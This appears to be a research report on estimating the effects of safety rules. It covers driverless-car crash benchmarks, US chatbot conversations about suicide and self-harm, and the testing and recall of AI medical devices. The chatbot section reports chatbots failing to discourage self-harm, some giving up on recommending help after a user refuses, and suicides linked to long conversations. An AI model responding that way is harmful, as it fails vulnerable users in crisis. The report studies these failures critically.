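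The benchmark still does not account for the time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including them makes sense for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo, but the result does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo's cars also drive empty part of the time, so they have fewer occupants to injure. That cannot explain most of the gap, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%.

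The choice of benchmark matters most when comparing cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix.

### The insurance institute's study

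The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with every report companies filed with NHTSA on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, then removed those with no counterpart in police data on human drivers.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
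| Records in the federal file | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 736 |
| Crashes a person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

The biggest cut, from 736 crashes to 159, relied on judgement. Companies had to report even a scraped bumper, whereas human drivers often don't report much more serious crashes, sometimes to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, which made up 22%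 of the 736.

Waymo's 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

That interval leaves out the uncertainty in the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, which is larger. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were a clear "yes", and counting those alone would put Waymo's rate 88% below that of human drivers. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes among the 736 would put it 83% above. Waymo's rate is lower only when minor crashes are excluded, so it matters whether the researchers excluded the right ones. The federal reports record police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest, which suggests that the sorting was sensible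 and that including the "maybes" was cautious.

The results also varied by city.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

Austin's figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer, Waymo's crash rate there would have been 48% below that of human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

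San Francisco is more puzzling, since Waymo reports its largest reduction in injuries there. Part of the explanation is that the institute's human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the denser city itself. Dense streets usually have more crashes, so the 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage. Even so, the two benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco are far apart, though both are careful. The institute estimates 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates 6.71, or about 4.6 before its correction for unreported crashes, which is still more than three times the institute's figure.

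### Severe crashes and wide margins

The most serious crashes matter most but are the hardest to measure. If crashes occur independently of each other, Waymo's count of three serious crashes is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, which is 85% to 99% below the 58 expected from human drivers. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but Waymo's own serious-crash rate is uncertain by a factor of about 14.

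For fatal crashes, even the comparison with human drivers is inconclusive. In the institute's data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, which would mean six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes two involving Waymo cars in that period, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. With two crashes where six were expected, the true difference could be anything from a 96% reduction to a 20% increase. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately.

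These margins would be a bigger problem for anyone studying a rule. Suppose a new standard halved Waymo's rate of serious crashes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need enough driving before the rule to produce nearly 50 such crashes, and the same distance afterwards. At the present rate, that is more than 4 billion miles in each period. For crashes with any injury, about 70 million miles in each period would be enough. In practice, researchers would have to rely on minor injuries and assume that the rule affects serious ones in the same way.

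### Missing mileage and a broken series

The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. The 159 crashes in its data also include 50 involving Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but neither company had published enough mileage data, and federal rules do not require companies to disclose it. Crash counts alone can't be used to compare the companies, because one with more crashes may simply have driven more.

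Tesla has since reported 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, with no injuries, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. That total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board, but Tesla's crash reports in the federal file include cars that had one. Dividing the reports by the mileage would therefore overstate the crash rate.

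In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports by location. The agency declined. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the reporting order as an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation, but this does not give outside researchers regular mileage data.

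The crash counts in the numerator are also hard to compare over time, because the reporting rule changed in June 2025. Before then, companies had to report any crash that caused property damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) introduced a $1,000 threshold for crashes that cause only property damage. Crashes below the threshold still count if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. A minor bump from behind while the car waits at a light usually no longer counts.

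Such bumps used to make up a large share of the record. In half of the institute's 736 crashes, the automated car was standing still and the damage was too slight for a person to report. Recorded crashes per mile would therefore have dropped in June 2025 even if the cars and everyone around them had behaved as before.

Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its rate of all crashes with a human benchmark because no human data match the new reporting rule. It expects no break in its figures for crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, since companies must report those under both the old and new rules. Researchers can therefore track these outcomes across the rule change, but not the rate of all crashes.

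### News reports against mandatory reports

California keeps an older record. Companies that test automated vehicles on its roads must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used the state's collision reports to check the news-based AI Incident Database, which listed only 75 driverless-car incidents over 128 months.

The two records overlap for 85 months. The researchers sorted each month in each record into one of six phases, from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that the records achieved:

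kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Late reporting does not explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction produced no significant correlation. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, whereas California received at least one collision report every month.

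This was a somewhat unfair test of the database, because California's record consists largely of minor collisions, while the news covers dramatic failures. The 75 incidents also include some from other states and some involving Teslas under human supervision. But anyone who used news reports to judge California's rules would face the same mismatch.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly count of incidents in the database was flat, and the rate per million miles, based on California's mileage data, drifted downwards. Abraham and colleagues attribute the volume of incidents to growth in driving rather than rising danger. Chance could easily have produced the downward drift (p = 0.27), so the data do not establish that the cars became safer.

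### Permits in different states

The human benchmark estimates how many crashes there would have been if people had driven Waymo's miles. Measuring a rule's effect would require an estimate of how many crashes Waymo's cars would have had without the rule. The 95% reduction in serious crashes could therefore have happened even if every rule on driverless cars had been useless.

Congressional Research Service (2026) describes varied state approaches to regulating driverless cars, with limited guidance from NHTSA. These differences seem to allow a comparison between Waymo's record in California, where state agencies control permits and the expansion of services, and its record elsewhere. Waymo's injury-crash rate averages 0.76 per million miles in its two California areas and 0.57 in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta combined.

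Streets differ between states, as the human benchmarks show, so the crash rates do not establish that California's rules make the cars a third more dangerous. Comparing the cars with those benchmarks does not isolate the effect of the rules either, because Waymo's largest reduction (90% in San Francisco) and its smallest (65% in Los Angeles) are both in California. Police records also differ. During the institute's study, the threshold for reporting property damage was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, and California's police data miss many minor crashes.

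Two problems would remain even with better crash data. Waymo presumably uses much the same software everywhere, so a change it made to satisfy California would also protect people in Phoenix. And a permit system may reduce harm mainly by keeping unsafe operators off the road, which a study of Waymo would miss because Waymo obtained its permits.

Permits also affect how much the cars drive, which can do harm as well as good. According to Waymo's figures, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a slow permit process delayed 10 million miles of service, and people drove those miles themselves, there would be about 31 more injury crashes. The increase would be smaller if some of the driverless miles were extra traffic, such as empty cars driving to their next passenger. Waymo's service reduces injuries overall as long as it replaces at least one human-driven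 mile for every 5.6 miles its cars drive.

### The suspension of Cruise

In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged them along the road. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. The institute's data include 38 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars in 2023 and none in 2024.

The crashes fell to zero because the suspension took Cruise's cars off the road. The suspension's effect on harm depends on what replaced them. If Cruise's cars were more dangerous than the average driver, removing them probably prevented injuries, and if they were safer, it may have caused some. Cruise had 32 such crashes in San Francisco over the whole study period. At the institute's crash rate for human drivers in the area, people would have had that many in about 13 million miles. Cruise's rate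 was lower only if its cars drove further than that, but the federal file does not include their mileage.

Other states cannot serve as a clean comparison group because Cruise withdrew its driverless cars from all public roads, not only those in California. The accident, the state's order and the company's fear of another accident came within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

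The suspension might also have made Waymo more careful. The institute's figures allow a rough difference-in-differences test of this, with Phoenix as the comparison city. The table shows Waymo's driverless crashes per million miles, with the number of crashes in brackets.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 rate ÷ 2023 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2.44 (6) | 1.41 (19) | 0.58 |
| Phoenix | 1.53 (10) | 0.96 (20) | 0.62 |

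Dividing 0.58 by 0.62 gives a rate in San Francisco about 8% lower than the trend in Phoenix would predict. But with so few crashes, the 95% interval runs from a 72% reduction to a tripling. Even a precise result would be hard to interpret, because any extra caution built into Waymo's software would probably have reached Phoenix too. Comparing the two years in San Francisco alone would have shown a 42% fall, which would have been easy to credit to the regulator.

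Changepoint analysis, which searches a series for dates when its level shifts, does not settle the question. Abraham and colleagues found five shifts in California's collision reports and linked one, in August 2023, to the suspension of Cruise. The news-based record does not show this shift, which is another sign of that record's weakness. But the shift came two months before the suspension. The series also counts collisions rather than collisions per mile, so a change in the amount of driving could have caused the shift. The researchers also analysed interventions statistically, but they consider models of this kind inadequate for determining risk without expert knowledge of the industry.

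### Changes in reporting duties

A duty to report crashes can itself reduce harm, because NHTSA uses the reports to find defects and can then order recalls. That benefit is hard to measure because the duty also creates the data, so there is no equivalent federal record from before 2021 to compare with the first years of the reporting order.

The 2025 change is slightly easier to study, because injury and airbag crashes remained reportable throughout. If fewer reports of minor bumps had caused NHTSA to miss defects, these more serious crashes might have become more common afterwards. But the change applied to every company on the same day, so no companies remained under the old order to compare against. Waymo was also expanding to new areas and updating its software at the time. Human drivers may also have behaved differently, for instance by taking more risks around cars they expected to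 brake for them.

Waymo's headline percentages are particularly unsuitable for such a study because they pool all of its driverless miles since 2020. An earlier edition of its dashboard reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes, compared with 95% now. Both figures include many of the same crashes and miles, and both are based on very few serious crashes. A researcher would have to split the downloadable data by date, which leaves even fewer crashes in each period.

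Rules that begin at different times in different places would make a better test, as they did for seat belts. San Diego's council voted in September 2026 to ask California for power over when and how robotaxis operate in the city. If the state gave cities that power, researchers could compare cities that acted early with those that acted late, although shared software would still make the difference harder to detect.

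At the federal level, NHTSA plans to make its reporting order a permanent regulation. The Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules also describes future tests for automated driving and metrics to track safety outcomes. If those metrics included every company's mileage before the tests became compulsory, researchers would at least have a baseline crash rate for the companies whose cars the tests might change or keep off the road.

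## Chatbots and self-harm: growing use and safer responses

Only the companies that run chatbots know how many conversations people have with them and how many go badly. Mengesha and colleagues used public figures to estimate these numbers for American conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimate that the number of conversations in which a chatbot replied badly rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while the share that went badly fell by nearly half. Nobody has established how much of the fall in that share, if any, a safety standard caused.

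### Defining what to count

The method starts with a "monitoring question", because a loose category such as chatbot harm lets each analyst count something different. The question specifies a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. Here the subject is US users' conversations with AI systems, and the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a system encouraging those thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

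The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources into an estimate. At tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. At tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

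The directions of the two trends determine the class:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

A fifth class, Unclassifiable, is for cases in which the evidence cannot establish both directions. A Mitigating class is compatible with rising total harm.

The paper rates three of its other four cases as Unclassifiable: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. It rates driverless cars as Mitigating, with a weight of 91%, because recorded incidents fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025. Part of that fall is probably an artefact of the looser crash-reporting rule of June 2025, since comparing two periods cancels out a reporting bias only if the bias is the same in both.

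### Rebuilding the US estimate

No company publishes the number of conversations that fit the self-harm question, so Mengesha and colleagues used tier 2 evidence. They started with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Around 18% of them were in the United States. ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main generative AI sites fell from about 75% to about 60% over the period, and dividing by that share adds the users of rival products. For January 2024:

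140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 = 34 million weekly US users

By December 2025 the figure was 243 million.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. For 34 million users, that is about 50,000 people a week, or 220,000 a month. Counting each as one conversation and adding up the months gives roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

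The last input is the share of those conversations with an undesired response, one that falls short of the behaviour OpenAI wants. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's test results to set this share at about 60% for the period up to July 2025, most of which had GPT-4o as the default model. They used 20% for August and September, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated GPT-5. They assumed that other companies' chatbots improved in step.

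| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

At the 2024 rate, 7.2 million of the 12 million conversations in 2025 would have included an undesired response. The estimate for 2025 is 4 million, which is 3.2 million (44%) lower. Growth in use added 1.10 to the natural logarithm of the number of such conversations, and better responses subtracted 0.59, for a net rise of 0.51.

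The 7.2 million is a counterfactual for the chatbots' behaviour, not for any law or company policy, because responses might have improved without one.

### How certain is the class?

Mengesha and colleagues give Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. To get these weights, they assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values within those margins many times and classified each draw.

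The method deliberately penalises disagreement among the draws, so the 58.6% is not the probability that responses improved. With these inputs, the harm rate falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rises by more than that in about 14%. The method subtracts 14 from 82, divides the resulting 68% among the four named classes, and assigns the rest to Unclassifiable.

A bigger problem is that the procedure draws harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share. If they misjudged the number of users by the same proportion in both years, both totals would be wrong but the rate would not change. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's test results. The factors of two and 1.5 are only rough guesses at the error in the estimates.

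### A peak in the middle of 2025

Yearly totals also hide a reversal. If ChatGPT's user numbers grew steadily between the published dates, the same inputs give these approximate monthly figures for the United States:

| Month | Relevant conversations | Undesired share | With an undesired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| January 2025 | 510,000 | 60% | 310,000 |
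| July 2025 | 1,070,000 | 60% | 650,000 |
| September 2025 | 1,270,000 | 20% | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590,000 | 8% | 130,000 |

About four-fifths of the bad conversations in 2025 happened before August. By December, the monthly total had returned to its January 2024 level, even though there were seven times as many relevant conversations. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but monthly harm had been falling for months by the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

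ChatGPT's growth has since slowed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* gave the same figure in October. If ChatGPT's traffic share stayed at 60%, the United States would have about 21 million relevant conversations in 2026. If the undesired share also stayed at 8%, around 1.7 million of them would include an undesired response, fewer than in 2024.

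### Test results and ordinary conversations

The shares of 60%, 20% and 8% come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult by choosing conversations likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, but news reports can leave this out. For example, ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis services 9% of the time, which appears to be the updated GPT-5's failure rate on the hard test.

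The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. If the true shares were a tenth as large, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The trend would be the same if the tests exaggerated every model's failures equally, but they may not have. If OpenAI picked cases because older models had failed them, newer models would tend to look better on those cases even if they were no safer overall.

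OpenAI's figures from real use are more relevant. The company estimates that undesired responses about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% as it introduced the updated model and other safeguards. That is close to the 60% reduction in going from 20% to 8%. But OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many undesired responses remained.

The earlier drop, from 60% for GPT-4o to 8% for GPT-5, is less certain. That is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared the models' answers in difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71–77% of ratings.

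The 2025 estimate is also uncertain because other companies' share of users was growing relative to OpenAI's. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personas and is popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Its users may raise suicide more or less often than ChatGPT's, and its responses may not have improved when ChatGPT's did. The next table shows how the estimate changes under less favourable assumptions.

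| Assumption about responses from August 2025 | Rate for 2025 | With an undesired response |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.33 | 4.0 million |
| ChatGPT and its rivals improved by only 52% | 0.43 | 5.2 million |
| ChatGPT improved as estimated, its rivals not at all | 0.43 | 5.2 million |
| ChatGPT improved by 52%, its rivals not at all | 0.49 | 5.9 million |
| No improvement anywhere | 0.60 | 7.2 million |

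The rate falls in every row except the last, so we can be fairly confident that it fell, but the fall could easily be half the published estimate.

The exposure figure may also be wrong, because OpenAI's 0.15% comes from software that looks for rare events among hundreds of millions of users. If that software wrongly flagged just one user in 1,000 (0.1%), two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. Mengesha and colleagues also applied this figure, from October 2025, to every month since January 2024. If people who joined later were more or less likely to be in crisis than early users, the estimate of threefold growth is wrong too.

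### Responses, injuries and deaths

Counting undesired responses does not measure injuries, and it treats a reply that leaves out a crisis line the same as one that encourages suicide. The total could fall while the most dangerous responses became more common, or rise while they became rarer.

Incident records contain very few actual injuries and deaths. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found two relevant individual cases of suicide for 2024, and six of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts for 2025. The database's assessed harm count for 2025 was much higher, between 10,014 and 110,025, because two entries covered thousands of conversations or chatbot personas. In the OECD's monitor, removing duplicates and general stories reduced 77 matches for 2025 to three cases. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide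 and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. These links do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, because some people among hundreds of millions of users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no influence.

Rating single responses may also miss some harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist". Her family, closest friend and human therapist did not know how much danger she was in. If someone talks to a chatbot instead of telling a person who could step in, the conversation can do harm even when each reply is acceptable. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* about a 14-year-old who died after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. They reviewed 1,331 reported incidents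 involving children and warn that harm can build up without any single reply crossing a safety threshold, though their data show associations rather than causes.

Chatbots may also prevent deaths by persuading people to seek help. To estimate the net effect, researchers would need to know what happened to users after their conversations, including those the chatbot helped.

### Why responses improved

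Enforcement of California's companion-chatbot law cannot explain the improvement in 2025, because the law took effect in January 2026. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI may have acted in anticipation, since legislators had been debating the bill, but the company was also under other pressures.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The lawsuit came too late to shape the model released that month, but it may have influenced the company's later changes. On 2 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI published a 120-day plan and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that follow safety rules more consistently. Two weeks later, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it announced that it would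 move users it identified as under 18 to a restricted version. It updated GPT-5 in October after working with more than 170 clinicians.

The lawsuit, the publicity, the pending law and OpenAI's own policy all preceded the October update, and one may have led to another. Because every possible cause affected the same models at nearly the same time, the response data cannot show why OpenAI made each change, though its internal records might.

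Legal pressure continued in 2026, so later improvements are just as hard to attribute. A court combined several mental-health lawsuits against OpenAI into a single California proceeding. In June, Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed the company over user safety.

### Newer tests

In OpenAI's own results, reported by Digital Trends, the company's newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

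Independent tests have found more mixed results. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down offers of outside help up to ten times. The chatbots recommended help in their first response in 99.7% of conversations, but differed widely in what they did after a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued for an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten.

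The researchers tested two versions of each of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version gave up sooner on recommending help. In OpenAI's two pairs, persistence fell by about half. It is unclear whether this made the newer versions more dangerous, because repeating a hotline number is not the only way to help. The four Claude models rarely repeated their recommendations but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has tested which approach best encourages people to seek help. A model can therefore improve on one measure and get worse on another, and nobody knows which measure predicts fewer injuries.

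*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used simulated people in crisis, including a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. It reports "high-intensity" harm rates of 8–12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. The test used different conversations and a different definition of failure from OpenAI's, so these figures do not contradict OpenAI's 99%. But they show that neither number can be taken as the rate at which chatbots harm real users.

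Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's technology, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that the chatbot missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers considered necessary. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports that hotline referrals became less common after the launch and that no alert reached a parent within an hour. OpenAI replied that linking parent and teenage accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said that some of its accounts had been linked long enough for the alerts to be active.

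OpenAI published its first report on teenage use on the same day. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI found that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, so this does not show that the reminder works. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random share of conversations.

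General benchmarks provide little evidence about suicide. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, includes 332 about mental health. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found that only 4.5% of these, about 15 conversations, concern a suicidal crisis. In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, with 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes that the benchmark's mix of topics does not match real use and that an OpenAI model grades the answers.

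### California's reporting law

California's rules offer a chance to measure the effect of a standard rather than of general model updates. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

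From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The only number they must supply is how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. Like incident counts, this number could rise simply because use grew or because the software flagged more people, rightly or wrongly. The reports will not include the number of relevant conversations, the quality of the responses or what happened to the users.

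An earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits. Operators would also have had to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Researchers could have used the first count as a rough measure of exposure and the second to track one kind of bad response.

The first reports should cover 2026, when the law was already in force, so there will be no figures from before the law to compare them with. Comparing them with figures from other states wouldn't help much either if companies run the same models everywhere. All 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested referred users to help, as the law requires of companion chatbots, but OpenAI was training its models to do so before the law existed.

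### Age limits as a natural experiment

A second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", should be easier to study because it requires settings that can differ between users. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). It replaces the 2025 law's rules for minors. The default settings for children include limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

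According to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws*, from 1 January 2027 operating system makers must offer a way to enter a user's age and pass the age bracket to apps that ask for it. The chatbot rules begin on 1 July 2027, and independent safety audits begin on 1 January 2029.

| Measure | Possible comparison | Outcome data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals, from January 2026 | California and other states, before and after | Undesired responses per relevant conversation, by state and month, from 2025 onwards |
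| Time limits for children, from July 2027 | Children in California and in other states | Self-harm injuries by age and state, and time spent on all chatbots |
| Protections that end at 18, from July 2027 | Users just under and just over 18 | Self-harm injuries per user, by exact age |
| Independent audits, from January 2029 | Each operator before and after its first audit | Results of the same tests on every release, and injuries among users |

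People a month short of their 18th birthday are much like people a month past it, so a sudden change in self-harm at that age could reveal the effect of losing the protections for under-18s. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity, would require exact ages, or at least the date on which a user's age bracket changed. It would fail if an operator applied the children's settings to everyone, and the effect would be harder to detect if many teenagers used adult accounts. Common Sense Media's testers found that accounts registered to adults did not switch to the teenage version even when the user claimed to be 13.

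Researchers should judge time limits by harm per child rather than harm per conversation, because a limit may work by reducing the number of conversations. They would also have to check whether children switch to chatbots with fewer protections.

Public health statistics alone would probably be too coarse to show whether a safety rule had reduced self-harm. Suppose a state records 1,000 hospital visits for self-harm among teenagers each month, and chatbots contribute to 2% of them. A rule that halved the chatbots' contribution would prevent ten visits a month, but chance can easily move the count up or down by 60. To detect the effect, researchers would need hospitals and coroners to record whether the person had been using a chatbot, and would need permission to match those records with the companies' data. They would also need the same information about users who came to no harm.

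Companies do not yet publish basic figures on how their safeguards perform. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media asks how many teenagers OpenAI fails to identify, how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often they fail to arrive. If companies began collecting these figures before July 2027, researchers would have a baseline for judging the new rules.

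## AI medical devices: testing before approval and later recalls

AI medical devices, unlike chatbots, have a public record of how much testing their makers reported before release. Some had a clinical study and many did not, so researchers can check whether the tested devices had fewer problems afterwards. In two studies of recalls, devices without a reported clinical study had more recalls, but several things besides the lack of testing could explain this.

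### How AI devices reach the US market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. For example, tongue depressors are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*). A class III device needs premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. Class II devices usually go through 510(k) clearance, where the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this.

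*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, most of them for radiology. The FDA had cleared 97% of the devices through 510(k), the lighter route. Public summaries reported a clinical study for 505 devices, but only 53 of those studies were clearly prospective, meaning they followed patients forward in time. Many of the others tested the software on existing records, and about half had no stated design.

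Evidence about patients' health is rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions to hospital. The researchers blame incentives, since trials are slow and expensive, investors reward clearance, and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not they improve health. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote one of the recall studies, gave MedTech Dive a simpler explanation: "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it."

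### Recalls with and without a study

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

Recalled devices without clinical validation averaged 3.4 recall events each, compared with about 2 for validated devices. These averages imply that roughly three-quarters of the recalled devices had no reported validation. After adjusting for type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

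*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the list of 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them.

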